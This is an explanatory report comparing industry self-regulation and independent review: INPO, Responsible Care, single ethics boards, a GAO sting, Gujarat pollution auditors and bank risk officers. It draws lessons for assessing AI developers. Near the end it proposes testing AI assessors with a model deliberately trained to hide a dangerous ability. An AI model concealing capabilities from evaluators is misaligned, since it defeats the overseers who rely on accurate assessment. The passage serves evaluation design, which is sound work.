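Equipment failures and a poor emergency response led to the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. The effects on health were very minor, according to Nilsen's *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* (2026), but utilities realised that one company's accident could ruin them all. They set up INPO to police safety at their plants alongside the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Membership is voluntary, yet every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs, according to Camacho's *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026).

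INPO does not look independent if judged by who appoints and pays it. The plants fund it, and its board consists of chief executives and other senior executives, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The U.S. NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes the arrangement as unique in that the industry oversees INPO but has also given it "ample authority to bring pressure for change on individual members".

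An inspection works roughly like this:

1. INPO assembles a team that includes staff from other utilities, who know from their own plants where problems tend to hide.
2. The team visits the plant and judges it against standards of excellence that the industry helped to write, which go beyond what the law requires. In 2011 INPO inspected 104 reactors at 66 sites every two years, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.
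3. The team briefs the utility's chief executive. INPO gives the plant a numerical grade, keeps it confidential and follows up on the problems.
4. At an annual conference, the chief executives meet in a closed session and see the industry ranked from best performer to worst, as described in Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*.

A chief executive can ignore a critical report from a subordinate, but he will find it much harder to explain a bottom ranking to two dozen people whose businesses depend on his plant avoiding a meltdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees took the title of *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) from this mutual dependence. He considered INPO a surprising success.

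The dependence is partly financial. The Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on liability for nuclear accidents, in effect makes the plants insure one another. The blogger Devanney argues that this is why they founded INPO so quickly, and claims that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. That may be overstated, but James Ellis, a former head of INPO, also lists insurance rates among the pressures on members. Camacho reports that insurers refer to INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price. A bad inspection can therefore cost a utility money even if no regulator hears about it.

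INPO has no power to close a plant, but its members know it can go to the NRC, which does. Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by 2000 INPO had twice given the NRC its own assessment of a plant. The NRC could then inspect the plant itself, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

Confidentiality presumably makes this system work better internally, because plant staff can admit mistakes without the press reporting them. But it also prevents outsiders from comparing INPO's grades with what later happened at each plant.

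### What the safety record can and cannot show

Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" and that it made today's high levels of safety possible. Wolak and Taylor, who compared how nuclear power and finance regulate risk, also credit INPO's thorough monitoring and strong incentives. But some of the official praise comes from close partners. The NRC has given INPO part of its authority over training programmes, and the two organisations jointly prepared the latest official account of US nuclear safety, the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026).

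The United States has had no comparable accident since 1979. This is encouraging, but serious nuclear accidents are so rare that a clean record is weak evidence of low risk. Suppose each reactor had a serious accident once every 4,000 years of operation on average. The country's roughly 100 reactors would then have a serious accident about every 40 years on average, but would still have about a 31% chance of running for 47 years without one.

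Researchers have more data on everyday performance. Camacho reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effects in 1998 and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. An INPO executive estimated that a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, so utilities also had a commercial reason to follow INPO's advice.

But no similar utilities stayed out of INPO, so there is no group to compare its members with. The government also tightened regulation after Three Mile Island, for example by creating a separate enforcement office within the NRC. Some of the improvement may have come from that, and some from operators gaining experience.

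Good operating figures can also hide danger. In autumn 2001, NRC inspectors suspected corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and prepared an emergency order to shut it down, but senior officials held off. When workers checked the reactor in February 2002, they found that corrosive fluid had eaten a football-sized hole in the steel vessel, leaving only a pencil-thin layer of stainless steel to hold back radioactive coolant, according to ProPublica's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Help With the Fine Print*. The NRC's inspector general concluded that officials had delayed largely to spare the owner the expense. The NRC's chairman disputed this, saying the agency had adequate technical grounds. Running the plant during those months would have improved its figures for time in operation while the risk grew.

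### Responsible Care: codes without checks

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so a careless company's accident hurt careful companies too, as in nuclear power.

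The industry's trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded with a program called Responsible Care. All of its members, about 180 companies in the late 1990s, had to adopt ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered matters such as preventing pollution, planning for emergencies and moving chemicals safely.

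They set no limits on pollution. A company had to reduce its waste continually, but it chose its own targets, and King and Lenox point out that it could meet the requirement by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent in a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the programme, but by 2000 it had expelled nobody for this.

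Supporters thought that meetings, shared know-how and embarrassment in front of peers would be enough. Critics expected companies to join to improve their reputations and then do little. King and Lenox, two business-school professors, tested which side was right.

### Did members pollute less?

They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a government database in which factories report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and measured how far actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

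The companies that joined tended to be larger, better known and more polluting than others in their sector. Once in the programme, they improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but that test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. So the study gives good reason to doubt that Responsible Care sped up its members' improvement, but only weak evidence that it slowed them down.

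Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade. Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members more, by turning critics' attention towards them.

Companies chose whether to join, and a company that expects trouble cutting its emissions may join to get help. Its slow progress would then look like the programme's fault. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to avoid this problem by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. For example, if Dow Chemical faced political pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care would become more attractive for the whole company. If Dow joined, its plant in Louisiana would become a member too, although nothing there had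 changed. They could estimate the effect of membership itself by comparing plants like the one in Louisiana with similar plants outside the programme.

The final version of their study, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9%. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year, so this increase offset roughly four years of normal progress.

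The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. An earlier draft of the study, which covered fewer plants, found no average reduction in pollution per employee and, in several versions of the analysis, an increase of 7–9%. The final version put that increase at 15.1%. The method also assumes that what a company learns at its plants in one state does not lower cleanup costs at its plants in another, which is debatable for a company like Dow that runs many similar plants. Still, neither study found the reduction that the industry had promised.

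King and Lenox compare membership of a safety programme to insurance to explain why joining might make a company pollute more. A company accused of negligence can reply that it follows the accepted code, and campaigners who cannot see inside its factories may move on to a company without that defence. With less outside pressure, managers can spend money elsewhere instead of on reducing pollution.

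### Fewer accidents, and little change after certification

The same two economists got a very different result for accidents. Their companion paper, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), covers 2,963 plants over the same years. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69.3%. A simpler method, which matches members with similar non-members, put the number prevented at only 0.66 per 100 plants. Both estimates favour the programme, which at the time had no outside certification and had expelled nobody.

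The most likely explanation is self-interest. An explosion wrecks the company's own equipment and stops production, so a manager who learns a safer method from another member has a strong reason to use it. Much of the harm from routine emissions falls on people outside the company, but the company has to pay to prevent it.

Critics pressed for outside checks. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaigning organisation, telephoned 192 member facilities and asked nine questions about policies the programme required them to make public. Only 58% responded, and of those only 17% answered every question. In 1996 the association introduced reviews by other companies, but these were not audits and did not identify breaches of regulations. When the campaigners repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of facilities could or would provide the information, according to *Third Party Certification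 and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014).

The association, by then renamed the American Chemistry Council, approved certification by outside auditors in 2002. It became compulsory from 2005, members had until the end of 2007 to obtain their first certificate, and they had to renew it every three years. In 2002 the industry was already answering its critics by pointing to reforms of this kind, as the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) shows. King later wrote that his work with Lenox had helped Responsible Care "achieve its promise", citing a government report, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*

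Later evidence does not support that optimism. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with non-members at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect of certification on emissions, although an early draft had pointed to a reduction. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same period.

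These results don't prove that certification did nothing. Companies knew from 2002 that they would be audited, and any that improved early would make the later effect look smaller. By then government rules had also caught up with many of the programme's requirements, which left members less room to outperform other companies. But a simpler reason to expect little from these auditors is that they certified management practices, and a company with excellent procedures for setting targets can still set easy ones.

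### What could explain the difference

| | INPO | Responsible Care before certification |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 26 utilities in 2011, all the nuclear operators | About 180 companies, alongside many non-members |
| Who checks | Visiting teams that include staff from other utilities | The company itself, with reviews by other companies from 1996 |
| What they check | How well the plant runs | Whether the company follows the codes |
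| Pressure on a poor performer | Ranking before other chief executives, insurance costs, referral to the NRC | Embarrassment at meetings, offers of help, a threat of expulsion not carried out |
| Political role | None | The association also lobbies for the industry |

Companies in both industries had a strong reason to fear an accident at another member, so shared exposure cannot explain the difference by itself. But utilities shared liability for accidents and depended on government permission to operate, while chemical companies mainly shared a reputation. King and Lenox note that a trade association can protect a reputation by changing public opinion instead of factory emissions.

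The association's lobbying therefore matters. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama appointed in 2010, found the same conflict between lobbying and setting standards in the oil industry. The American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards and lobbied against costly regulation. An industry representative told the commission that the institute's standards had sunk to the "lowest common denominator", a level almost every operator could easily meet. INPO works only on safety and reliability, so it has no other goal that a strict standard could undermine.

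King and Lenox emphasise sanctions. They suggest that self-regulation may need penalties administered by "informed outsiders", people independent enough to punish a member and expert enough to know when it deserves punishment. INPO and the NRC divide these qualities. INPO's inspectors have the expertise, while the NRC has the independence and can close a plant. Chemical companies also had government regulators, but their trade association had no comparable practice of inspecting members' plants and reporting members to those regulators. Competition law also made penalties harder to impose, since it often restricts how far rivals may punish one another for breaking a joint agreement.

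The history of certification suggests that outside auditors are not enough on their own. They were independent of the companies' management, but the codes gave them little to enforce. The fall in accidents shows that penalties are not always necessary, at least where members gain directly from the advice. A shared body probably needs penalties most for risks that fall mainly on people outside the member companies, and least for sharing information that benefits every member, such as the Frontier Model Forum's warnings about flaws.

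### How far the comparison goes

The nuclear and chemical industries differ in nearly all of these features, so comparing them cannot show which matters most. There were few nuclear utilities, and regulation shielded them from much of the competition that chemical companies faced. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* points out that utilities also had less reason to worry about trade secrets and competition law when they opened their plants to one another.

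The evidence is also uneven. Researchers could test Responsible Care because many chemical companies stayed out of it, and members and non-members both reported their emissions. Nobody has been able to test INPO this way, so the evidence for its good reputation is weaker than the evidence for Responsible Care's bad one. If every chemical company had joined Responsible Care in 1990, observers might have seen emissions fall by half and concluded that the programme was a success.

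*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes a law requiring major frontier AI developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialised insurer that they own together. Developers would then share some liability, as nuclear utilities do, so each would have money at stake in the others' safety. The insurer could also inspect them and charge careless ones more. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the idea, and he accepts that it would not happen without government intervention. Insurers would also have to price accidents that have never occurred.

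The conditions behind INPO's success are now changing. Only one of the nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Oklo, which had not joined, hoped to do so soon. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, which had not joined either, said it was too early to commit to a system designed around large reactors before the NRC had explained how it would oversee small ones. The objection is reasonable, but an accident at a start-up that had not joined INPO would still damage every utility that belongs to it.

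The NRC has also proposed cutting its annual inspection hours at existing plants by 40%, according to an internal document described by Nilsen, although the inspectors permanently stationed at each plant would stay. Nieh has defended reduced inspections by citing the industry's strong safety culture. An NRC employee told Nilsen that the agency's inspectors had found significant problems that the plants had missed. INPO may be able to cover some of the lost inspections, but it would find it harder to pressure a stubborn member if the NRC became less willing to act on INPO's reports.

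## Medical research: from many hospital ethics boards to one

The nuclear and chemical industries added shared reviewers to the checks their companies already had. In medical research, the US government has instead cut the number of reviewers. A drug trial at ten hospitals used to need approval from each hospital's ethics board. For most federally funded trials, one board now decides for all the hospitals.

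### What a review board does

An institutional review board is a group of at least five people who decide whether researchers may carry out a study on people. Congress began to require these boards in 1974, after the press revealed that the US Public Health Service had left African American men with syphilis untreated for decades in a study at Tuskegee, Alabama. Much of this section comes from *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

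Researchers send the board a protocol, the detailed plan of the study. The board checks that the plan keeps risks as low as possible, selects participants fairly and tells them enough to decide whether to take part. It can approve the protocol, require changes or reject it. Researchers generally cannot enrol anyone until the board approves, so it has a veto, which many reviewers of AI models lack. If a study carries more than minimal risk, a majority of the board must meet to discuss it, including at least one member who is not a scientist. The board must also review such a study again at least once a year.

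Ethics boards developed inside the universities and hospitals that did the research. When several hospitals joined a trial, each sent the protocol to its own board. They did this partly because they feared liability if they relied on an outside board that broke the rules. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which oversees research funded by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), removed much of that fear. In 2010 it told a hospital in North Carolina that it would hold the outside board responsible for the board's own violations.

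When ten hospitals' boards approved a trial, each board's decision covered only its own hospital, so each patient was not protected ten times over. But all the hospitals followed a common protocol, so an objection at one of them could lead the trial's sponsor, usually a drug company or a research institution, to change the plan everywhere. The economic analysis by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, lists among the benefits of a single board fewer duplicate reviews, earlier starts and less need to reconcile boards' differing decisions. Reconciling those decisions takes time, but it is also how patients at one hospital benefit from a careful board at another.

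### From permission to requirement

Under FDA's *Cooperative research* rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 1981), institutions in a joint study "may use joint review" or rely on another qualified board's review. In 2006, FDA moved from allowing shared review to recommending a single board for trials at several sites.

Agencies that fund research later began to require a single board. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced in 2016 that it expected one for the multi-site studies it funds, starting in 2018. A similar requirement took effect in January 2020 under the Common Rule, a set of regulations on human research that HHS shares with other federal agencies. The rule makes an exception where the law, including tribal law, requires more than one board, as Hurley explains in *FDA Proposes New Rule on Cooperative Research to Harmonize with Common Rule*. The funding agency can also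 decide that a single board is inappropriate for a study. HHS did this in October 2020 for some research during the COVID-19 emergency, according to its *Single IRB Exception Determinations*.

These requirements do not cover a drug trial that a company pays for itself. In September 2022, FDA's *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022) proposed to cover such trials, but FDA had not made the rule final by July 2026. A government plan to speed up trials, published in June 2026, listed it only as a potential rule, according to Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer* (2026). The formal process can take more than a year, according to BioCentury's *Tracking FDA's TrialBlazer reforms* (2026). In the meantime, companies may use a single board but do not have to.

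FDA's proposal does not specify who chooses the board, and one commenter, quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, complained about the omission. Under the Common Rule, the funding agency names the board, or the lead institution proposes one, subject to the agency's approval. The Association of American Medical Colleges supported wider use of single boards but wanted exceptions, a two-year transition period and a pilot programme.

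### Approval times and costs

Supporters of the change mainly promise speed. Commercial boards, which belong to no hospital or university and charge for their reviews, often take on the role of single board because they have the staff and experience for it. (GAO calls them independent boards, and some may be non-profit.) GAO asked 11 organisations that run boards how long they take, and a few gave figures:

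| Type of board | Submission to first review | Submission to final approval |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial | About 1 week (four boards) | About 3 weeks (two boards) |
| Attached to a hospital, university or other institution | 3 to 8 weeks (three boards) | About 18 weeks (two boards) |

GAO warns that its sample does not represent boards in general. The 18-week figure looks especially unrepresentative. GAO cites a 2019 study by Berry and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, which examined 263 government, hospital and university boards. Final approval took an average of about 25 days at government boards and 44 days at university boards. The study gave no average for commercial boards. University boards are slow partly because their members are mostly unpaid and have other jobs. Some of these boards also try to improve a study's design, which takes longer than checking it for harm but may make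 the results more useful.

None of these figures compares a trial under one board with the same trial under many, but using many boards could make delays more likely. If each of ten hospital boards independently has a 20% chance of taking more than two months, there is an 89% chance that at least one will. The other hospitals can usually start without it, though the sponsor may wait longer to recruit enough patients.

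HHS's 2026 plan, *Operation TrialBlazer*, puts the delay from board approval, contract negotiations and other requirements at up to 13 months. That figure doesn't separate out the time spent on board approval. Hospitals would still have to negotiate contracts under a single board. A single board would also add some paperwork, because each hospital normally signs an agreement with the board about who is responsible for what.

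FDA also expects a single board to cut costs, mainly by avoiding duplicate reviews, but this is a forecast, and some of the cost may only shift to others. A hospital that once relied on unpaid faculty members may now take part in a trial whose sponsor pays a commercial board, and NIH lets researchers charge a single board's fee to their grants. Voluntary accreditation, a check on quality, costs a board between about $13,000 and $91,000 at first and up to about $28,000 a year afterwards. FDA and OHRP officials told GAO there was no evidence that it improves the quality of reviews.

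### Does the change protect participants?

GAO found in 2023 that neither FDA nor OHRP had assessed how well boards protect the people in studies. Inspectors check whether a board follows the regulations, which is easier to determine. Government advisers had been recommending better measures since 1998.

The main obstacle is that nobody has a validated way to measure how well a board protects patients, according to several research reviews cited by GAO. A patient may be harmed because of the drug, a careless doctor or bad luck, and a study may harm nobody because the board prevented it or because the study was safe from the start. Federal agencies considered a national database of harmful events, which they could have used to compare boards, but dropped the idea after many commenters doubted that the comparison would be valid.

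Boards therefore mostly track what they can count, such as the number of reviews, how long they take and whether customers are satisfied. A single board could do well on all three measures while missing more dangers than the boards it replaced. It could also catch more, because its members see many similar trials and have time to study them.

A trial of oxygen treatment for premature babies shows why more boards may not help. It ran at 22 American sites between 2004 and 2009, before the single-board requirements. OHRP later found that the consent form approved by the board at the lead site, the University of Alabama at Birmingham, left out reasonably foreseeable risks, including a possibly higher risk of death with less oxygen. Babies in the lower-oxygen group did die at a significantly higher rate. OHRP's finding covered only the lead site, so it does not show that every board missed the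 problem, and OHRP paused its compliance action while it worked out what counts as a foreseeable risk. But boards that read the same protocol and share the same assumptions about normal care can easily miss the same risks.

### The undercover test of 2009

GAO has tested commercial boards by sending them a fake study that they should have refused. Kutz (2009) described the test to Congress in *Human Subjects Research*. His investigators invented a company with a mailbox for an address and a device that surgeons would put inside women to help them heal after surgery. The device matched several of FDA's published examples of "significant risk" devices. The investigators also forged a medical licence and a CV for the lead researcher.

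They sent the protocol to three commercial boards, chosen because they asked for less paperwork at the start than others did. The responses were very different:

- One board asked for a copy of the results of the animal tests that the protocol mentioned. An employee later called the protocol "awful" and "junk".
- Another asked for a surgical diagram and raised questions about the timing and location of the tests. A member called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board" and said the board had voted unanimously to reject it.
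- The board that approved the study decided the device was "probably very safe". It asked for a consent form that someone with a fifth-grade reading level could understand, then voted unanimously in favour.

The board that approved the fake protocol had accepted a false claim that FDA had already cleared the device for sale, although a search of FDA's online database would have turned up no clearance. The board also never saw the animal results. ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials* identified the board as Coast IRB of Colorado. Coast said it had been mistaken to trust in the credentials of its distinguished members. It soon announced that it would close once other boards had taken over its studies, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*.

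The investigators also set up a fake review board and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company asked it to approve a new clinic for a trial that involved invasive surgery, and five other companies inquired about its services. HHS listed the fake board in its directory and approved the fake company's written promise to follow the ethics rules, even though the promise named the fake board as the reviewer. Three employees handled about 600 registrations and promises a month, and HHS officials said they did not check whether the information in them was true.

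GAO's test shows that boards can disagree completely about the same dangerous study, and that the promise of quick approval attracts some customers. Three boards, picked for their light paperwork, are too few to show how often commercial boards fail. GAO did not send the protocol to any hospital or university board, so the test cannot show that commercial boards are worse than those. None of the three boards questioned the forged licence or CV, which suggests that even a careful board relies on applicants to be honest about who they are.

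### Two companies review much of the research

Commercial boards make up about 2% of American review boards, but their share of the drug research recorded in the FDA's data rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021. In 2021 they overtook university boards, which had 42%. The pandemic probably exaggerated the change, because it disrupted research at universities and hospitals. But the commercial share had already reached 41% in 2020, and the single-board requirements were expected to push it higher.

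Two companies, WCG and Advarra, handled about 92% of the commercial boards' share of this research in 2021, or roughly 44% of the total. Both grew by buying other boards, and both had private-equity owners, who typically build up a company and then sell it at a profit. Most of the experts GAO interviewed worried that a focus on profit or speed could distract such boards from the risks to participants. Some also praised the training and resources the investors paid for.

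The boards GAO studied had rules to limit the conflict. Some barred members from owning shares in the company and kept them away from the staff who win new business. Neither FDA's regulations nor the Common Rule requires such rules for a conflict that affects the whole organisation.

A hospital's own board has conflicts of interest too, because the hospital earns money and prestige from research. A 2015 survey of academic board members by Campbell and colleagues, cited by GAO, found that 25% of those who reported conflicts had voted on a study in which they had one. Switching to a commercial board therefore replaces conflicts involving colleagues and the employer with one involving paying customers.

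The single board may also know less about what happens at each hospital. For four of the five institution-based boards in GAO's sample, the board's own staff or its institution's compliance office routinely visited studies at that institution. None of the four made such visits when it acted as the single board for another institution, and two of them said they relied on that institution's compliance staff to report problems. Only two of the six commercial boards made routine visits. A single board can judge a written plan well from a distance, but it will have more trouble noticing that a hurried doctor is not explaining the risks.

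### Few inspections

When a few boards review so many trials, the government's inspections of those boards become more important. FDA averaged 133 inspections a year between fiscal years 2010 and 2021 and reached roughly 13% of the organisations that run boards each year. OHRP averaged about seven and reached less than 1%. OHRP's inspections are more thorough, but it had only three or four people working on compliance.

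FDA found problems serious enough for official action in 4% of its inspections overall and 7% of those at commercial boards. The difference may partly reflect how FDA chooses which boards to inspect, since it takes earlier findings into account. OHRP had been unsure of its authority over commercial boards before 2018, so it did not complete a routine inspection of one until 2022, when it found violations.

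Consolidation could make inspection easier, because a government with few inspectors can cover a large share of drug trials by examining two companies closely. When choosing which boards to inspect, FDA already gives heavy weight to the number of studies a board reviews, although GAO found that some boards report wrong numbers. One organisation reported the combined total for its eight boards as the figure for each.

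Regulators could now find it harder to act on a bad inspection. Other boards could absorb Coast's studies when it closed, but they would struggle to take over all the trials that WCG or Advarra reviews. OHRP has also lost staff, including its director, to layoffs and a hiring freeze under the Trump administration, according to JD Supra's *In First Project, NACHRP—Successor to SACHRP—Tackles Oversight After 'Unchecking the Box'*.

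### The sponsor's choice and the lost second opinion

This merger differs from those at OpenAI and Boeing because the remaining board is outside the research team. The scientist running a trial does not set the board members' pay or decide their promotions, and the board can still veto the trial.

The risk comes instead from who chooses the board. Suppose three hospitals had joined the fake trial of 2009, each using a different one of the three boards. Patients would have been in danger at one hospital, the one whose board approved the trial. If one board picked at random had decided for all three, there would have been a one-in-three chance that patients at every hospital were in danger and a two-in-three chance that none were. On average, patients at one hospital are exposed either way. But a sponsor that wants quick approval doesn't pick at random, and may look for the most lenient board.

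The hospitals would also lose the warning that comes from disagreement. In the miss-rate example, either of two reviewers could stop a danger, but a hospital board can protect patients at other hospitals only if those hospitals learn of its objection. Refusals by two of the three boards would have given the third hospital a strong reason to look again, whereas with a single board there is no second opinion to compare with its decision.

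If sponsors had to tell a new board about any earlier refusal, they would face a tougher check and could still keep most of the speed. The Common Rule also helps by requiring the funding agency to accept the board, and FDA could add a similar requirement for company-funded trials. Someone other than the sponsor could pay the board, as in an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat. For the most dangerous studies, such as the first use of a new type of drug in people, a second review may be worth a few extra weeks.

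The same applies to an AI developer that replaces several outside assessors with one. This may save time and give the remaining assessor better access, but the developer should not be free to choose whichever assessor is easiest to satisfy. Regulators could also borrow GAO's method, which some experts recommend for medical boards, and occasionally give assessors a case with a known serious flaw. For example, an AI assessor might receive a model deliberately trained by its developer to hide a dangerous ability. Repeated tests would let regulators measure directly how often each assessor misses a serious problem, though a single failure would prove little.

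## Who picks and pays the reviewer: auditors in Gujarat and risk officers in banks

It is easier to tell whether a factory has picked a lenient auditor than whether a drug company has picked a lenient ethics board, because pollution is easier to measure and nobody can reliably measure how well a board protects patients. In the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed who chose and paid the auditors of 233 factories, then checked the auditors' readings against new measurements (*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, 2013). They decided by lottery which factories took part, so their study has a proper comparison group, which the histories of Boeing and INPO lack.

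### How factories bought their audits

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit, because government inspections had failed to enforce pollution limits. Each factory in the study hired and paid a private audit firm. The auditors visited three times a year, for about a day each time, to measure pollution in the waste water and chimney gases. They sent their report to the factory and the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

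The court foresaw the conflict of interest and set rules to limit it. Audit teams needed degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, and had to renew their certificates every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator could decertify inaccurate auditors and close factories that exceeded pollution limits.

These rules did not work. Regulators, auditors and factory owners all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Audit prices also seemed too low for thorough work. A thorough audit cost between about $425 and $850, and textile factories, which made up most of the sample, were at the top of that range. Factories that reported a payment had paid about $510 on average, and some people said a report could cost as little as $210. At $210, an auditor could hardly have taken all the required samples. Several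 of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their audit business because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit.

The regulator distrusted the audits and barely read them. Factory owners then sued to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator never followed up on them, but they lost.

### The new scheme

The experiment covered all 473 factories in two industrial regions, Ahmedabad and Surat, that had to submit this kind of audit. For 2009 and 2010, 240 of them carried on as before. The other 233 joined a scheme with different rules:

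- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool of research money paid the auditor a flat fee of about $960, enough for a proper audit and a small profit.
- Technical staff, usually from engineering colleges, went back after a random 20% of visits and repeated the measurements, typically within a week. The auditors knew this might happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate third of auditors earned about $745, the middle third $850 and the most accurate third $1,120.

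More auditors applied to join than the experiment needed, probably because it paid well.

### More honest reports and cleaner factories

The auditors' dishonesty is easiest to see in their readings of particulate matter, the soot and dust from a factory's chimney. The legal limit was 150 parts per million. The researchers counted how many readings fell just below it, between 75% and 100% of the limit.

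| Share of readings just below the limit | Factory chose and paid the auditor | Researchers assigned and paid the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat measurements | 19% | 14% |
| Gap | 54 points | 25 points |

Day-to-day variation in pollution would scatter the auditors' readings on both sides of the limit, not pile them up just below it. The gap therefore gives a rough minimum for the share of false readings, at least half under the usual arrangement and at least a quarter under the new one. Not every false reading hid a violation, since an auditor who skipped the sampling might make up a plausible number for a clean factory too. But the repeat measurements were generally much higher than the auditors' figures, and the researchers found the same pattern for the other pollutants they studied.

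The new scheme roughly halved the problem, but even with independent pay and selection, some auditors were still dishonest or careless.

Factories under the new arrangement also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups. Biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water, averaged about 300 milligrams per litre under the old arrangement and about 150 under the new one. Particulate matter averaged more than 250 parts per million and less than 200, respectively. The typical factory under the new arrangement still exceeded the particulate limit, but by about half as much as under the old one.

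Factories had a reason to react to honest reports because the regulator sometimes punished heavy polluters by closing them or cutting off their electricity. Many already had treatment equipment, which the researchers say they had installed under pressure from the regulator and left idle because polluting cost even less than running it. An honest report could be enough to get an owner to switch it on.

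A second experiment, which overlapped with the first, tested whether more frequent review would have worked as well. The researchers hired retired staff of the regulator to inspect about half of a larger sample of 961 factories more often, raising the average from 1.4 inspections a year to 3.1. The regulator sent these factories more than twice as many violation notices but did not impose significantly more of the costly penalties. In the preliminary results, pollution fell about half as much as under the new audits, too little to distinguish from chance. The inspectors had no financial tie to the factories, so independence alone did not guarantee an effect, and it also mattered whether a bad finding had consequences.

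### What the design can and cannot separate

The lottery provides strong evidence that the changes together made reports more accurate and factories cleaner. It doesn't show how much each change contributed, because random assignment of auditors, the central pool and the repeat measurements all began at the same time in the same factories. Perhaps the repeat measurements caused nearly all of the improvement, and auditors the factories had chosen would have reported just as honestly if they had expected a second visit.

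The new scheme changed who paid the auditors, but it also paid them nearly twice the average price under the old one. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from giving them enough money to do the tests. A company that kept control of its auditor but paid generously might get part of the same benefit.

Pay for accuracy started a year later, so we can compare the two years. But that comparison isn't randomized, and by the second year the auditors also had more experience of the scheme and had seen that the repeat visits really happened.

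To separate the effects of the three changes, the researchers would have had to test them in different combinations. Three changes that can each be on or off make eight combinations, which would have left about 59 factories in each group. Duflo and colleagues expected the changes to interact, and groups that small would have made the interactions difficult to detect. For example, an auditor whom the factory cannot dismiss has less to gain from lying, so a smaller reward is enough to keep him honest.

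The scheme added little cost, which the researchers put at about $400 per factory per year for proper audits and $180 for the repeat measurements. They valued the reduction in pollution at about $7,275 per factory, using the charges that China and Colombia levy on polluters. They call these estimates tentative, partly because they could not measure well what the factories spent on cutting pollution, and they do not claim to have shown a net benefit to society.

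They also doubt that the scheme would help as much at Gujarat's largest polluters. The auditors there are engineering colleges and similar institutions, which have more reputation to lose than a small private firm. An AI assessor with a strong scientific reputation might likewise resist pressure better than Gujarat's private auditors did.

### Risk officers in American banks

In banks, the chief risk officer does a similar job from the inside, as part of the second line of defence, and the bank sets the officer's pay. The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 let researchers compare banks that had given the post different powers.

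In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had significantly better share returns and return on equity during the crisis. Banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did worse than other banks. This fits the argument that a reviewer should not answer to the people who want to grow the business.

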